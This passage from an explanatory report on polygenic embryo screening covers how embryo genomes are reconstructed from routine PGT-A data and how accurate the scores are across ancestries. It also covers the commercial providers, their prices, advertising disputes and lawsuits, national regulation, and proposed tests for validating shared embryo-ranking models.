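Even this figure includes differences between families, which the parents' own DNA largely determines. If the ten children's scores varied as much as those of the general population, the errors amount to about 5% of the population variance. Siblings have only half that variance, so the errors are roughly 10% of the variance among siblings. Ranking embryos with such scores would lose about 5% of the expected fall in liability, which is small compared with the loss from having one fewer embryo to choose from.

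The method recovers only inherited variants, so it misses new mutations that arise in the egg, sperm or embryo. These mutations cause a substantial share of some early developmental disorders, including autism and intellectual disability. Kumar and colleagues also did not establish how accurate the scores are for embryos with abnormal chromosomes.

Biopsies take cells from the future placenta, but this matters less for polygenic scores than for chromosome counts because inherited variants are the same in nearly all of an embryo's cells. Chromosome errors can arise later, and Progress Educational Trust reports that Cambridge researchers observed some that were present only in cells destined for the placenta. A clinic that relies on the routine chromosome test may therefore discard a viable embryo before anyone calculates its score.

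The reconstructed genomes also let the team combine rare and common variants. Among the embryos of the couple with a harmful *BRCA1* variant, the predicted odds of breast cancer varied 15-fold when the team used both *BRCA1* and the polygenic score, compared with threefold for the score alone and 4.5-fold for *BRCA1* alone. The laboratory work is good evidence that the team could identify which variants each embryo had inherited, but the 15-fold range is a prediction calculated from disease in adult volunteers.

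### Scores from the routine chromosome test

Kumar and colleagues needed array data from each embryo. *ImputePGTA* aims to get similar results from the much sparser sequencing that many clinics already order for PGT-A. Herasight describes the method in roughly four steps:

1. The company sequences both parents' genomes from blood or saliva. It can add long reads, which cover longer pieces of DNA than standard sequencing does.
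2. It sorts each parent's variants into the two copies of each chromosome, a step called phasing. Long reads help because one read can span several variants. Grandparents' DNA helps further.
3. A hidden Markov model compares the embryo's scattered reads with the parents' chromosome copies and finds the most likely pattern of inheritance.
4. The program fills in the rest of the embryo's genome from the parents' DNA and calculates the scores, along with their uncertainty.

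This little data is enough because embryos inherit DNA in long stretches. A person carries two different alleles at roughly two million positions. At the usual depth of 0.002 to 0.004 reads per position, 4,000 to 8,000 of an embryo's reads fall where a given parent has two different alleles. The embryo receives that parent's DNA in perhaps 60 stretches, so each stretch has about 70 to 130 useful reads. One read is weak evidence because it may come from the other parent's chromosome, but a hundred are usually enough to show which of the parent's two copies of the stretch the embryo inherited.

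Phasing errors make the task harder. If the program wrongly switches from one copy of a parent's chromosome to the other, the mistake looks like a real exchange of DNA between the copies, and the model has to detect it from the same few reads. The correlation between reconstructed and true genotypes was 0.92 with short reads alone, 0.96 with long reads added and 0.99 when the company also had DNA from grandparents.

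Herasight tested the method on simulations, published genomes from a large family, and six embryos from four couples, all of which had since been born. Only two of the six embryos had the sparse data that most clinics now produce, and their scores differed from the children's by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. The other four had array data, and their scores differed by an average of 0.023 standard deviations.

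The company estimates that uncertainty in the reconstruction reduces the gain from selection by 5 to 10%. That fits the error it measured. If the errors are normally distributed, an average difference of 0.16 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20, or 8% of the variance among siblings, which would reduce the gain by about 4%. In the earlier example, where choosing among five embryos lowers a 10% risk to 5.9%, a gain 5 to 10% smaller would leave the risk at 6.1 to 6.3%.

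The estimate assumes good phasing. Phasing from short reads depends on reference collections of other people's genomes, so it is likely to be worse for parents whose ancestry is poorly represented in those collections. These couples' scores are already less accurate, and they might lose a little more accuracy in the reconstruction unless the company also used long reads.

Another group has shown that routine embryo tests contain usable genetic data. *Ultra-low-coverage genome-wide association study* used 17,844 embryo samples with an average depth of 0.04, at least ten times that of typical PGT-A data, and inferred genotypes accurately enough for a GWAS. It also found biases that depended on the sequencing platform and the kit used to copy the DNA. These biases could become shared errors if a provider did not correct for them.

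### How one provider can reach almost any clinic

According to Herasight, about 60% of IVF cycles in the US include PGT-A. The company says that before *ImputePGTA*, patients who wanted comprehensive genome data on their embryos needed their clinic to send the biopsies to one of two US providers with specialised laboratory methods. Now Herasight can help patients obtain the raw data from a PGT-A test they have already had, and then sequence the parents itself.

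Because the clinic needs no new equipment and doesn't have to choose a provider, one set of scores can spread more widely. A wrong weight in Herasight's model could affect patients in many countries, at clinics that had never evaluated the model or agreed to use it. Those clinics might also not know which patients had used the scores, which would make it harder to trace the children if someone later found a fault.

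The same data could also make couples less dependent on one company. A PGT-A file is not tied to a particular set of weights, so a couple could give it to a second provider with a similar method and compare the rankings. But the second ranking would repeat any fault in the original laboratory data.

### A breast cancer score in sisters and embryos

In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a score in sisters and then applied it to embryos. They declared no conflicts of interest and were funded by CITIC Group, the conglomerate whose name is in the Changsha hospital's name, and by public bodies in Hunan province.

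The sister study is small, but it covers an ancestry that the British tests do not. It included 184 Han Chinese women, 74 of whom had been diagnosed with breast cancer. Each unaffected sister was older than her affected sister had been at diagnosis, so she had had at least as long to develop the disease. None of the women carried a known high-risk mutation.

The team compared three published scores. The most accurate used 263 variants and weights suited to East Asian women. With that score, the probability that a randomly chosen patient scored higher than a randomly chosen unaffected sister was 0.60 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.68). A score developed mainly in Europeans reached 0.58, compared with about 0.64 among unrelated women in other studies.

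Some drop is expected even if δ equals β, because a patient's sister shares half of her genetic variation and so has, on average, about half of her excess score. A score that reaches 0.64 among unrelated women should reach only about 0.57 when patients are compared with their sisters. The Chinese result fits that expectation, so it doesn't show that the European score fails within families, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate loss.

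The odds of breast cancer were about four times as high for women in the top 10% of scores as for the other women. The interval runs from 1.7 to 9.6, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

The team then calculated the 263-variant score for 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles for couples trying to avoid a single-gene disease. Within a typical cycle, the highest and lowest scores were about 25 percentile points apart. The parents' scores limited the choice. When both parents were in the top fifth of the distribution, 71% of their embryos were also in it, and fewer than 2% were in the bottom fifth. Such a couple could rank their embryos, but a rule excluding every embryo in the top fifth would leave them with few or none.

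In the simulated choices described earlier, selecting by score instead of by appearance lowered the chosen embryo's risk ranking by 10 to 12 percentile points. Near the middle of the distribution, 10 points are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Kumar and colleagues found that each standard deviation of their breast cancer score multiplied the odds of the disease by 1.6 in women without a *BRCA* variant. If the same held here, a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation would lower the odds by about 11% and a daughter's lifetime risk from 10% to 9%. About half of all embryos are male, and breast cancer is rare in men, so the average reduction in risk per child would be about half a percentage point.

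Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between an embryo's score and its appearance. A couple with three embryos should therefore expect ranking by score and ranking by appearance to put the same embryo first only about a third of the time. When the rankings disagree, the couple must decide whether a slightly lower risk of cancer decades later is worth passing over the embryo that looks most likely to implant. Wang and colleagues did not transfer any embryos based on the score, so their study cannot show whether choosing by score would lead to fewer births.

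### From the biopsy to adult health

The evidence covers some of the links between a biopsy and a healthier adult and leaves others untested.

| Link | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The biopsy gives the right score | Ten children in the study by Kumar and colleagues and six in Herasight's | Only two of the children had sparse PGT-A data |
| The score predicts which sibling develops a disease | Tens of thousands of siblings, most of them British | Psychiatric disorders and most non-European ancestries |
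| The top-ranked embryo is as likely as others to lead to a birth | No direct test | Clinics would have to compare birth rates after choosing by score and by appearance |
| The child chosen by score stays healthier as an adult | No direct test | The oldest screened children are still in primary school |

The measured losses are small for the best-studied diseases. If errors in reading the embryo's DNA reduce the gain by 5% and a lower within-family effect reduces it by another 5%, the risk in the earlier example falls from 10% to 6.3% instead of 5.9%. Klausner and colleagues showed that failed transfers reduce the benefit more. If choosing by score caused more transfers to fail, couples would more often end up with their second- or third-choice embryo.

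## Evidence from commercial embryo screening

Companies have sold polygenic embryo screening since 2019, but they have published much more about the clinics they work with than about the children born after screening. The commercial record shows how few companies supply the scores and roughly how many families a mistake could have affected so far.

### Who sells the scores, and for how much

Genomic Prediction, founded in 2017 and based in New Jersey, was the first company to sell embryo scores. Three newer US companies, Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, now get most of the attention. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* compared what the three offered in spring 2026. The table also includes Genomic Prediction's own description of its Embryo Health Score.

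| Provider | What it scores | How the embryo's data reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | Heart disease, diabetes, some cancers and mental illness | Its laboratory uses the same biopsy as for PGT-A |
| Orchid | Disease risks only | The clinic sends a biopsy for whole-genome sequencing |
| Nucleus | Diseases, height, IQ, eye and hair colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness | The patient uploads data from another laboratory, or a partner clinic arranges the test |
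| Herasight | Diseases, height, body mass index, longevity and IQ | The patient obtains raw PGT-A data, or the company's own laboratory analyses embryo cells |

All four were still in business in 2026. Genomic Prediction's position is the least clear. In April its co-founder returned as chief executive, and the company's *Laurent C.A. Melchior Tellier Returns to Original Role as CEO* (2026) called its technology "widely used". BriefGlance's *Founder Returns to Helm of Controversial Gene-Screening Firm* doubted that the company was as active as this suggested. On 30 April another firm, GenEmbryomics, announced that it and Genomic Prediction would sequence genomes for $499 per embryo. Genomic Prediction had the announcement withdrawn and denied any partnership, according to GlobeNewswire's *CORRECTION* (2026).

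A fifth company, MyOme, employed some of the researchers who worked with Kumar to rebuild embryos' genomes. It appears not to have published a price for an embryo service, or the number of clinics or patients using one.

Embryo screening prices vary widely. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo in 2025, or $12,500 for five. Nucleus launched its embryo analysis at $5,999 in June 2025, and AsiaNews' *From IVF to genetic optimisation* (2026) gave its price as $10,000 the following March. NPR found prices of up to $50,000. AsiaNews estimates that IVF itself costs at least another $20,000 per cycle. Patients who need IVF would pay that anyway, but some people now have IVF only to create embryos to choose from, which *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) calls elective IVF.

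In the earlier example, choosing among five embryos lowered a 10% risk by 4.1 percentage points. At $10,000 per couple, preventing one case of that disease would cost about $244,000, and at $50,000 it would cost about $1.2 million. If couples selected against ten such diseases at once, the cost per case prevented would fall to about $71,000 at the lower price. These figures leave out the cost of IVF and assume the scores work as well in practice as in the model.

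### Clinics that can offer the test and couples who use it

Genomic Prediction reported in 2021 that about 200 clinics on six continents used its services. A single contract can add many clinics. In 2022, for example, the company licensed its testing platform, LifeView, to Ovation Fertility, which runs laboratories for fertility physicians across the US (Ovation Fertility, 2022).

Nucleus Genomics grew in the same way. It announced its first partner clinic in August 2025 (*Beverly Hills Fertility Becomes First Clinic to join Nucleus IVF+ Network*) and had worked with 25 clinics by March 2026. That month it announced joint ventures with Abu Ghosh Fertility Group in Jordan and with Indira IVF, India's largest fertility chain, which has more than 160 clinics (Nucleus Genomics, 2026). By May it was advertising an expansion "across 160+ clinics" (*Southern California Reproductive Center Joins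 Nucleus IVF+ Network as Patient Demand Accelerates*, 2026), and it has since put the number at more than 170. Most of those clinics belong to Indira, which had only recently agreed to introduce the test.

The number of couples is far smaller. Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born. Nucleus also has a waiting list of more than 3,000 patients, which indicates interest in the service rather than use of it.

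*Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of an interview with Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, gives a much larger figure for Genomic Prediction, which it says had tested more than 120,000 couples by June 2025. But Genomic Prediction also sells PGT-A and tests for single-gene diseases, and the total does not separate these from polygenic scores. If 1% of the couples had ordered a polygenic score, that would be 1,200, possibly more than its three rivals combined.

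IVF leads to roughly 95,000 births a year in the US. If the newer companies have helped to select 300 children, that is about 0.3% of the IVF births and 0.008% of all births in the US in one year. Even if all their parents had used the same 400-variant score, the frequency of each risk allele among a year's newborns would have fallen by about 0.0001 percentage points. Current use is much too small to have a measurable effect on genetic diversity.

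Four companies nevertheless account for most known sales, and some clinics favour one provider. Beverly Hills Fertility, for example, has what Nucleus calls an exclusive partnership, which gives the clinic's patients "streamlined access" to Nucleus's software. Patients there could still take their data elsewhere, but they would have to know that other providers exist and how to reach them.

### Links between rival companies

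Competing providers train their scores on many of the same GWAS and biobanks. Two of them have also shared data on the embryos themselves. Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo product in 2025 in partnership with Genomic Prediction. Genomic Prediction's laboratory measured the embryos' DNA, and patients could have Nucleus calculate scores from the resulting files. If the laboratory misread a variant, both companies' scores would contain the mistake, and a couple could not have detected it by comparing the two reports.

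Expertise has also moved between the companies. Nathan Treff, who co-founded Genomic Prediction and led its 2020 sibling study, became Nucleus's chief clinical officer. Genomic Prediction sued Treff and Nucleus, alleging that they misused trade secrets, including its methods for reading embryos' DNA and its LifeView software. It also accused Treff of breaking confidentiality and non-compete agreements.

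In November 2025 a federal judge in New Jersey denied an injunction. According to Manatt (2025), the law firm that defended Nucleus and Treff, the judge found too many disputed facts to conclude that Genomic Prediction was likely to win, and no harm that a trial could not remedy. The decision did not settle whether anyone had taken secrets. Nucleus's lawyers had argued that the supposed secrets were standard industry practice, public information or documents that Genomic Prediction had freely shared during the partnership. Both sides' accounts imply that the two companies' methods overlap.

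Nucleus has since released Origin, a family of nine disease models, with open weights, so anyone can legitimately copy the numbers used to calculate the scores. Sadeghi said in the company's announcement that the aim was to "set a global standard". Independent researchers can look for faults without the company's permission. Other providers can also adopt the models, which would spread any undetected fault beyond Nucleus's own customers.

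### India and the Middle East

Indira performed nearly 42,000 IVF cycles in its last financial year. If embryos were ranked in 1% of those cycles, that would be about 420 cycles a year, perhaps as many as the three newer US companies have handled in total. At 36%, it would be about 15,000, the size of the national programme in the earlier examples. Nucleus says its analysis will become part of routine care at Indira's clinics. Neither company appears to have published how many patients have used it.

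Price may keep uptake low. AsiaNews reports that Indira earned about $193 million in the 2025 financial year, or roughly $4,600 per cycle. Nucleus usually charges $10,000, more than twice that amount. It did not announce a price for India, and it would probably have to charge much less to reach most of Indira's patients. A joint venture may give Indira a share of the income, and therefore a financial reason to recommend the test.

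There is little evidence on how accurate the scores are across ancestries. Cordogan and colleagues tested Nucleus Genomics' nine published scores in non-European participants in All of Us, but few people in that US cohort have South Asian or Middle Eastern ancestry. No published study appears to have tested the scores in siblings from either region. *Genomics Goes Public*, Nucleus's 2025 announcement of the models, promised forecasts "across diverse ancestries". When the company announced the Indian and Jordanian deals, it described how common diabetes, hypertension and heart disease are in the two regions, but gave no figures for the scores' accuracy there.

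Biobank results allow a rough estimate of how much embryo ranking would help couples in India. Nucleus's best score, for type 2 diabetes, explains 22.9% of the variance in liability. Using a score that accurate to choose among five embryos would lower a child's risk from 20% to about 10.1%. In the studies described earlier, scores for people of South Asian ancestry kept between 54% and 73% of their accuracy in Europeans. If the diabetes score lost as much accuracy, the risk for an Indian couple's child would fall to between 11.4% and 12.5%. Ranking would still help, but less than couples would expect from the European figure.

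This estimate could be too optimistic. Most of the South Asian volunteers behind the 54% figure live in Britain, with British diets and medical records, and they are genetically much less varied than India's population. Even a rough estimate is difficult for Middle Eastern couples, because the main comparisons by Martin, Alemu and their colleagues give no separate figure for that region. A provider that also used American or British averages as the starting risk could give every Indian family the wrong absolute risk for diseases that begin earlier or are more common in India.

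AsiaNews notes that the deal gives Nucleus access to a lot of genetic data. Those data could eventually make the scores more accurate for Indian families, but only if someone links them to health records. Researchers can't use embryos' DNA to learn which alleles cause disease until the children grow up, so the parents' medical histories would be useful much sooner.

Indian law limits what Nucleus can sell. BriefGlance's *Genetic Optimization IVF Expands to India and the Middle East* (2026) explains that a 1994 act prohibits sex selection, and AsiaNews reports that selecting embryos for non-medical traits is also illegal. Nucleus therefore leaves those traits out of its Indian reports and does not disclose an embryo's sex.

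Even when the sex is withheld, a ranking by absolute risk can still favour female embryos, as described earlier. Listing a separate risk for prostate cancer would reveal that an embryo is male. Nucleus has not said publicly how its Indian reports handle either problem.

The same question of ancestry arises in Hawaii, where a Nucleus partner treats many patients from Japan, Korea and China. Nucleus Genomics' *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network* (2026) gives average risk reductions for couples with five embryos, including 42% for breast cancer and 67% for type 1 diabetes, without naming the ancestry they apply to. The company's published predictions were for couples of European ancestry. For breast cancer, with a lifetime risk of 12.3%, a 42% reduction implies an r² of about 0.12. If the prediction lost as much accuracy in East Asian women as in the studies described earlier,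 the reduction would be 25% to 35%.

The Hawaiian figures are lower than some that Nucleus published earlier. In 2025 it told couples with five embryos to expect a reduction of more than 50% in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. The Hawaiian figures are 55% for Alzheimer's disease but 42% for breast cancer and 35% for heart disease.

### Disputes over accuracy and advertising

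Herasight's most specific charge against Nucleus was that nine of Nucleus's disease scores seemed to be public models from the PGS Catalog. Nucleus answered that charge for the nine diseases covered by its later release, Origin, since outsiders can inspect the new weights. Outsiders still cannot tell from Origin which weights were used to rank earlier customers' embryos.

In November 2025, when Nucleus put more than a thousand advertisements in the New York subway, critics also alleged that it had used AI-generated testimonials and plagiarised technical papers. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025) reports that Sadeghi responded mainly by accusing competitors and did not substantively rebut the allegations. Herasight competes with Nucleus for customers and so has an interest in criticising it, but anyone with the files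 can check whether two sets of weights match.

One of the subway advertisements claimed that "IQ is 50% genetic". That figure describes heritability, not how well a company can predict IQ from an embryo's DNA. The intelligence score that Karavani and colleagues tested in 2019 explained only 4.3% of the variance. Newer scores are better, but a buyer who reads 50% as the test's accuracy will greatly overestimate it.

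Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reports a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest predictions, it implies an r² of about 0.19. Few couples would otherwise have transferred the lowest-scoring embryo, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten instead of one at random would add about half as much, or seven points. If the projection uses the score's accuracy among unrelated people, and the score's effect is half as large within families, the gain would be between three and four points.

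Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence does not support the scores' accuracy, safety or clinical value, especially for traits such as IQ. The companies replied that their estimates are state of the art and carefully validated. Both statements can be partly right, because the sibling tests support several disease scores fairly well but support predictions of intelligence much less.

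Nucleus's slogan, "Have your best baby", has drawn a different objection. Eric Turkheimer, a behavioural geneticist, has called Nucleus and Orchid "new eugenics companies", according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*. Sadeghi answered that "best" means using science to reduce disease risk, with predictions of traits such as height for those who want them. Fechtel (2026) makes a similar complaint about Herasight in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, arguing that such companies press parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life.

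In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry set up to regulate itself, found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, and recommended that the company change its marketing. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The division cannot fine a company, but it can refer a case to the government. In December the slogan still appeared in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

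The ruling concerns what Nucleus told customers, so it does not establish that any embryo was wrongly ranked. Exaggerated claims of accuracy can still harm many customers, because they all see the same claims. A couple who believe a score is twice as accurate as it is may pass over an embryo more likely to implant, or undergo IVF they do not need.

### Lawsuits over an older test

No court appears to have ruled on the accuracy of a polygenic embryo score. The law firm Migliaccio & Rathod's *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation* seeks clients among the two companies' customers for a possible class action, on the grounds that the companies may have overstated what their scores can predict.

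The Independent's *Patients misled by genetic-testing companies and discarded healthy IVF embryos, lawsuits claim* (2026) describes class actions over PGT-A against the laboratory companies Genomic Prediction and CooperGenomics. The patients allege that the companies misled them about the test's ability to reduce miscarriages, leading them to discard healthy embryos. These claims are unproven, but clinics that share a test can all make this kind of mistake. Clinics had used PGT-A for years before the dispute reached the courts.

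Such a mistake would be hard to challenge, as a related case shows. A federal judge in Colorado dismissed a proposed class action against a chain of fertility clinics because none of the patients claimed that their own tests were inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*. Customers of polygenic screening would find it even harder to make such a claim. A child's illness does not prove that the ranking was wrong, since the score only estimates probabilities, and nobody can observe how healthy children from the unused embryos would have been.

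### What the law allows

US federal law does not limit which diseases or traits a company may score in embryos. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to extend its medical device rules to tests that laboratories develop for their own use, but a federal court in Texas struck down that plan in March 2025. According to TBPN Digest, Nucleus tries to stay outside the device rules by not recommending which embryo to implant and by presenting its trait predictions as something other than medical diagnosis.

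This leaves a gap in responsibility. The provider calculates the risks, and the clinic transfers the embryo without having checked the calculation. The couple choose the embryo, though they are the least able to judge the score. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticised Nucleus for making genetic counselling optional.

States can set their own requirements. New York approves individual laboratory tests, and the New York State Department of Health's *Genomic Prediction Clinical Laboratory, Inc* lists the company's LifeView embryo test as approved. The entry covers an array test of saliva and embryo biopsies and does not mention polygenic scores, so it is poor evidence that the state has assessed the risk predictions. TBPN Digest reports that Nucleus could not offer its service in New York during its subway campaign. By March 2026 Nucleus listed a New York clinic among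 its partners, and it now claims to operate in almost all 50 states.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the screening was not ready for clinical use (ASRM, 2025). The clinics in Southern California and Hawaii still announced their partnerships with Nucleus the following spring and summer.

In the UK, clinics may test embryos only for purposes that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act allows, such as avoiding a serious inherited condition or finding chromosome abnormalities that could prevent a live birth. Ranking embryos by polygenic scores is not an allowed purpose. But data protection law gives patients a right to copies of their personal data, so they can request the raw file from a permitted PGT-A test and send it to a US company for ranking. The act does not apply to a company that analyses the file abroad. A clinic that knowingly used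 the ranking to choose an embryo would have a much weaker legal position, but the patient could ask for a particular embryo without explaining why.

Patients who use this route are hard to count because neither the clinic nor the regulator has to see the report. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) addresses the wider problem that technology now reveals more about embryos than is clinically useful, and asks where to set limits.

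Germany and France also restrict embryo testing mainly to serious inherited disease. Live Science (2026) published an argument that the US should learn from countries that regulated early, because leaving selection to the market could let parents go from avoiding disease to choosing intelligence, athleticism or skin tone. National rules have limited force while data can cross borders. A Herasight customer interviewed by NPR lives in Canada, and the Hawaiian clinic treats patients from at least five other countries.

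### Births so far and the search for shared errors

The first child known to have been selected as an embryo using a polygenic score was born in 2020. Screening companies have since reported births but no systematic results. No published study appears to have compared pregnancy or miscarriage rates between embryos ranked by polygenic score and those ranked by appearance, or to have followed the children's health.

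Surveys mostly measure public opinion, which is not evidence of patients' experience. Nucleus cites research in which nearly three quarters of US adults supported advanced genetic screening during IVF, including for conditions that appear late in life. The customers NPR interviewed mainly wanted to avoid diseases they knew well. One man with type 1 diabetes hoped not to pass it on, and his wife said the screening gave them "a sense of peace". James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, worries that parents who paid for a healthy or clever child will later feel that the child has let them down.

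No one has observed a population-wide shared error in commercial embryo screening, but one could easily exist unnoticed. Few children have been born from embryos ranked with these scores, most of the diseases being scored will not appear for decades, and no public registry records which version of which score each family used.

Type 1 diabetes is one of the first diseases that could reveal a faulty score, because it often begins in childhood. Suppose that 0.5% of children would develop it without screening, and that a score reduces the risk by 67%, as Nucleus predicts for couples with five embryos. Among 300 children, an average of 0.5 would develop the disease if the score worked and 1.5 if it were worthless, a difference that chance could easily hide. Among 5,000 children, the averages would be about 8 and 25. A fault that serious would then be obvious if someone had followed the children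 and knew which score was used to select them.

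## How shared embryo-ranking models should be validated

Professional societies in the US and Europe say clinics should not yet offer polygenic embryo screening, because nobody has shown that it benefits patients. Supporters reply that research on siblings has already tested the scores, and that a trial long enough to satisfy the critics would take most of a lifetime. If a provider skips a test that would have revealed a fault in its model, the fault affects every clinic that uses the model.

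### What counts as proof

Geneticists separate three claims about a test. Analytic validity means the laboratory reads the DNA and calculates the score correctly. Clinical validity means the score predicts disease. Clinical utility means people who use the test are better off than they would be without it.

*Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* (Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, 2024), a review for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, concluded that clinical utility was unproven. It found no reports of short-term or long-term outcomes, and only one study comparing embryos' scores with those of the children later born. The college had only just published standards for polygenic scores in adults, and none existed for embryos. ESHRE, the European society for reproductive medicine, calls the clinical utility "low to non-existent" even where some analytic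 validity can be shown.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine would allow embryo screening of this kind only in research supervised by an ethics board. It warns that relative risks mislead patients. For type 1 diabetes, a 35% relative reduction is 0.12 percentage points, because 0.34% of people in the US have the disease. The society also accepts that nobody can properly assess long-term predictions until the decades they cover have passed. If clinics had to wait for that evidence, they could not use an Alzheimer's score until almost 2100, however good the research behind it.

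Supporters call the sibling tests a natural experiment because chance decides which alleles each sibling inherits. This is a good argument for clinical validity, and the sibling results described earlier support several disease scores. It doesn't establish clinical utility, because those siblings weren't selected as embryos. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (Haining, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) reports another objection, that researchers with commercial interests produced much of the favourable evidence. Independent teams could address this objection by repeating the tests, without waiting for any children to grow up.

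The wait for results makes randomized trials impractical for some outcomes but not for others. Suppose researchers randomly assigned couples to choose among five embryos either by score or by appearance. If choosing by score cut the risk of a disease from 10% to 5.9%, a trial with about 680 children in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is feasible, but the researchers might have to wait 60 years for the result. The wait would be much shorter for pregnancy, miscarriage and childhood diseases, so it does not rule out trials of those outcomes.

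A score that only states probabilities can be tested against the records of many children. Progress Educational Trust objects that events could never definitively validate or falsify such a score, but that is true only for a single child. If the predicted risk is 5.9% and the real risk is 10%, the records of about 300 children would give an 80% chance of detecting that the score is worthless.

### The Melbourne assessment

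A University of Melbourne group assessed embryo scores using the framework doctors use for any medical screening test. According to Polyakov's (2026) summary of the result in *Want a tall, smart child?*, the predictions are extremely uncertain, nobody can yet examine the benefit for late-onset diseases, and models suggest gains of perhaps a few IQ points or one to three centimetres of height. Some of the same researchers had already called the screening "not ready for prime time" in *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*.

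*Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) shows that polygenic scores for adults do badly by one standard measure of screening. When the cutoff is set so that 5% of the people who stay healthy test positive, a typical score detects 11% of those who later fall ill, while a good screening test would detect 80%. For a disease that affects 10% of people, only one in five of those above the cutoff would develop it.

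This measure suits high-risk exclusion, in which couples reject embryos that score above a cutoff, but it is a poor guide to how well a score ranks embryos. For a disease with a 10% risk, a score that detects 11% of cases, too few for a screening test, has an r² of about 0.04. If it were equally accurate within families, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would still reduce the risk to about 7.2%.

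The framework is more helpful on harms. Polyakov, medical director of a fertility clinic, points out that IVF raises the risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy and preterm delivery. A fertile couple who have IVF only to rank embryos take on these risks for an uncertain benefit, while a couple who need IVF anyway face them whether or not their embryos are ranked. Haining and colleagues suggest that the ethics of the two cases are very different, and the evidence required could differ too.

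### Five tests before a provider sells a score

Some of the tests a provider could run in advance come from published proposals, and others are inferred from the errors described in earlier sections.

*Empirical evaluation of analytic validity of polygenic scores* (Lin, 2026) contains the fullest proposal on laboratory accuracy. It also lists what a provider seeking accreditation would have to show about a score's predictions: accuracy within and across ancestries, the uncertainty in each person's score, and calibration, meaning predicted risks match observed ones.

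| Test | Measure | Error it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat assays of one embryo | Difference between repeat scores, relative to the spread among siblings | Misread or missing variants | Published for adult DNA; inference for embryos |
| Siblings outside the training data | Within-family effect as a share of the population effect | Weights that reflect ancestry or upbringing | Published |
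| Separate results by ancestry | Observed cases divided by predicted cases | Misstated risks | Published |
| Rankings in families of mixed ancestry | Change in the chosen embryo's ancestry | Rankings that favour one ancestry | Inference |
| Panel of unselected traits | Change in each trait among those chosen | Side effects | Inference |
| Uncertainty in the ranking | Chance that the higher-ranked embryo has the lower genetic risk | Choices that rest on trivial differences | Published for scores; inference for rankings |

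Lin's team calculated scores for 115 traits using DNA from six people whom two Australian research groups had genotyped repeatedly as a quality check, including one person genotyped 106 times. Repeat scores from the same kind of array and the same software were almost identical. Scores differed mainly when the reference panel used to fill in unmeasured variants lacked some of the variants in the score. This usually mattered little, but it could matter a lot if a missing variant had a large effect. The team therefore proposes that every report include a quality score, the share of the score's variance that the available variants capture. If a missing variant accounts for a tenth of the variance, the quality score is 0.90.

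The DNA came from cell lines, which supply plenty of high-quality material. An embryo biopsy supplies only a few cells, and Grebe and colleagues list damage during the biopsy, copying errors and differences between an embryo's cells as further sources of error. A fair test would take two biopsies from each of many embryos donated to research, without telling the laboratory which biopsies came from the same embryo. If the error were as large as Herasight's data implied for sparse chromosome tests, two repeats would put a pair of sibling embryos in the same order about 88% of the time. Repeats at one laboratory can't reveal a faulty probe, so the second biopsy should go to a laboratory with different equipment.

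Herasight itself says that providers should test scores both in people outside the training data and within families. Because so many existing tests used UK Biobank, the most informative new test would use siblings from a cohort that no provider has trained on. For a disease with a 10% risk and a score with an r² of 0.10, about 400 sibling pairs in which only one sibling has the disease would usually be enough to distinguish a score that keeps its full effect within families from one that loses half. The provider should then use the within-family effect in its risk calculator.

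A provider can check calibration by dividing the number of observed cases by the number predicted, separately for each ancestry group. A ratio of 1.3 means the group had 30% more cases than predicted. This test can detect misstated risks, but it can miss a ranking that favours embryos with less of one ancestry. To check for that, a provider could simulate embryos from parents of mixed ancestry, rank them and compare the top-ranked embryo's ancestry with the couple's average. In the earlier example, a false difference of two standard deviations shifted the child's ancestry by 0.8 percentage points. About 300 simulated families would be enough to detect a shift of that size, without waiting for anyone to develop a disease. A shift would justify investigation but wouldn't prove bias, because some differences in risk between populations are real.

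To check for side effects, an outside body should choose the panel of unselected traits before the provider sees any results, so that the provider can't leave out unfavorable ones. The panel should include fertility, which declined in dairy cows bred for milk yield. Parkinson's disease is another candidate, because *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) cites research that links higher IQ to a greater risk of the disease. Counting cases among adult siblings would reveal only large side effects, because the biggest test so far had only 21,539 pairs. For smaller ones, the provider would have to rely on genetic correlations estimated from family data.

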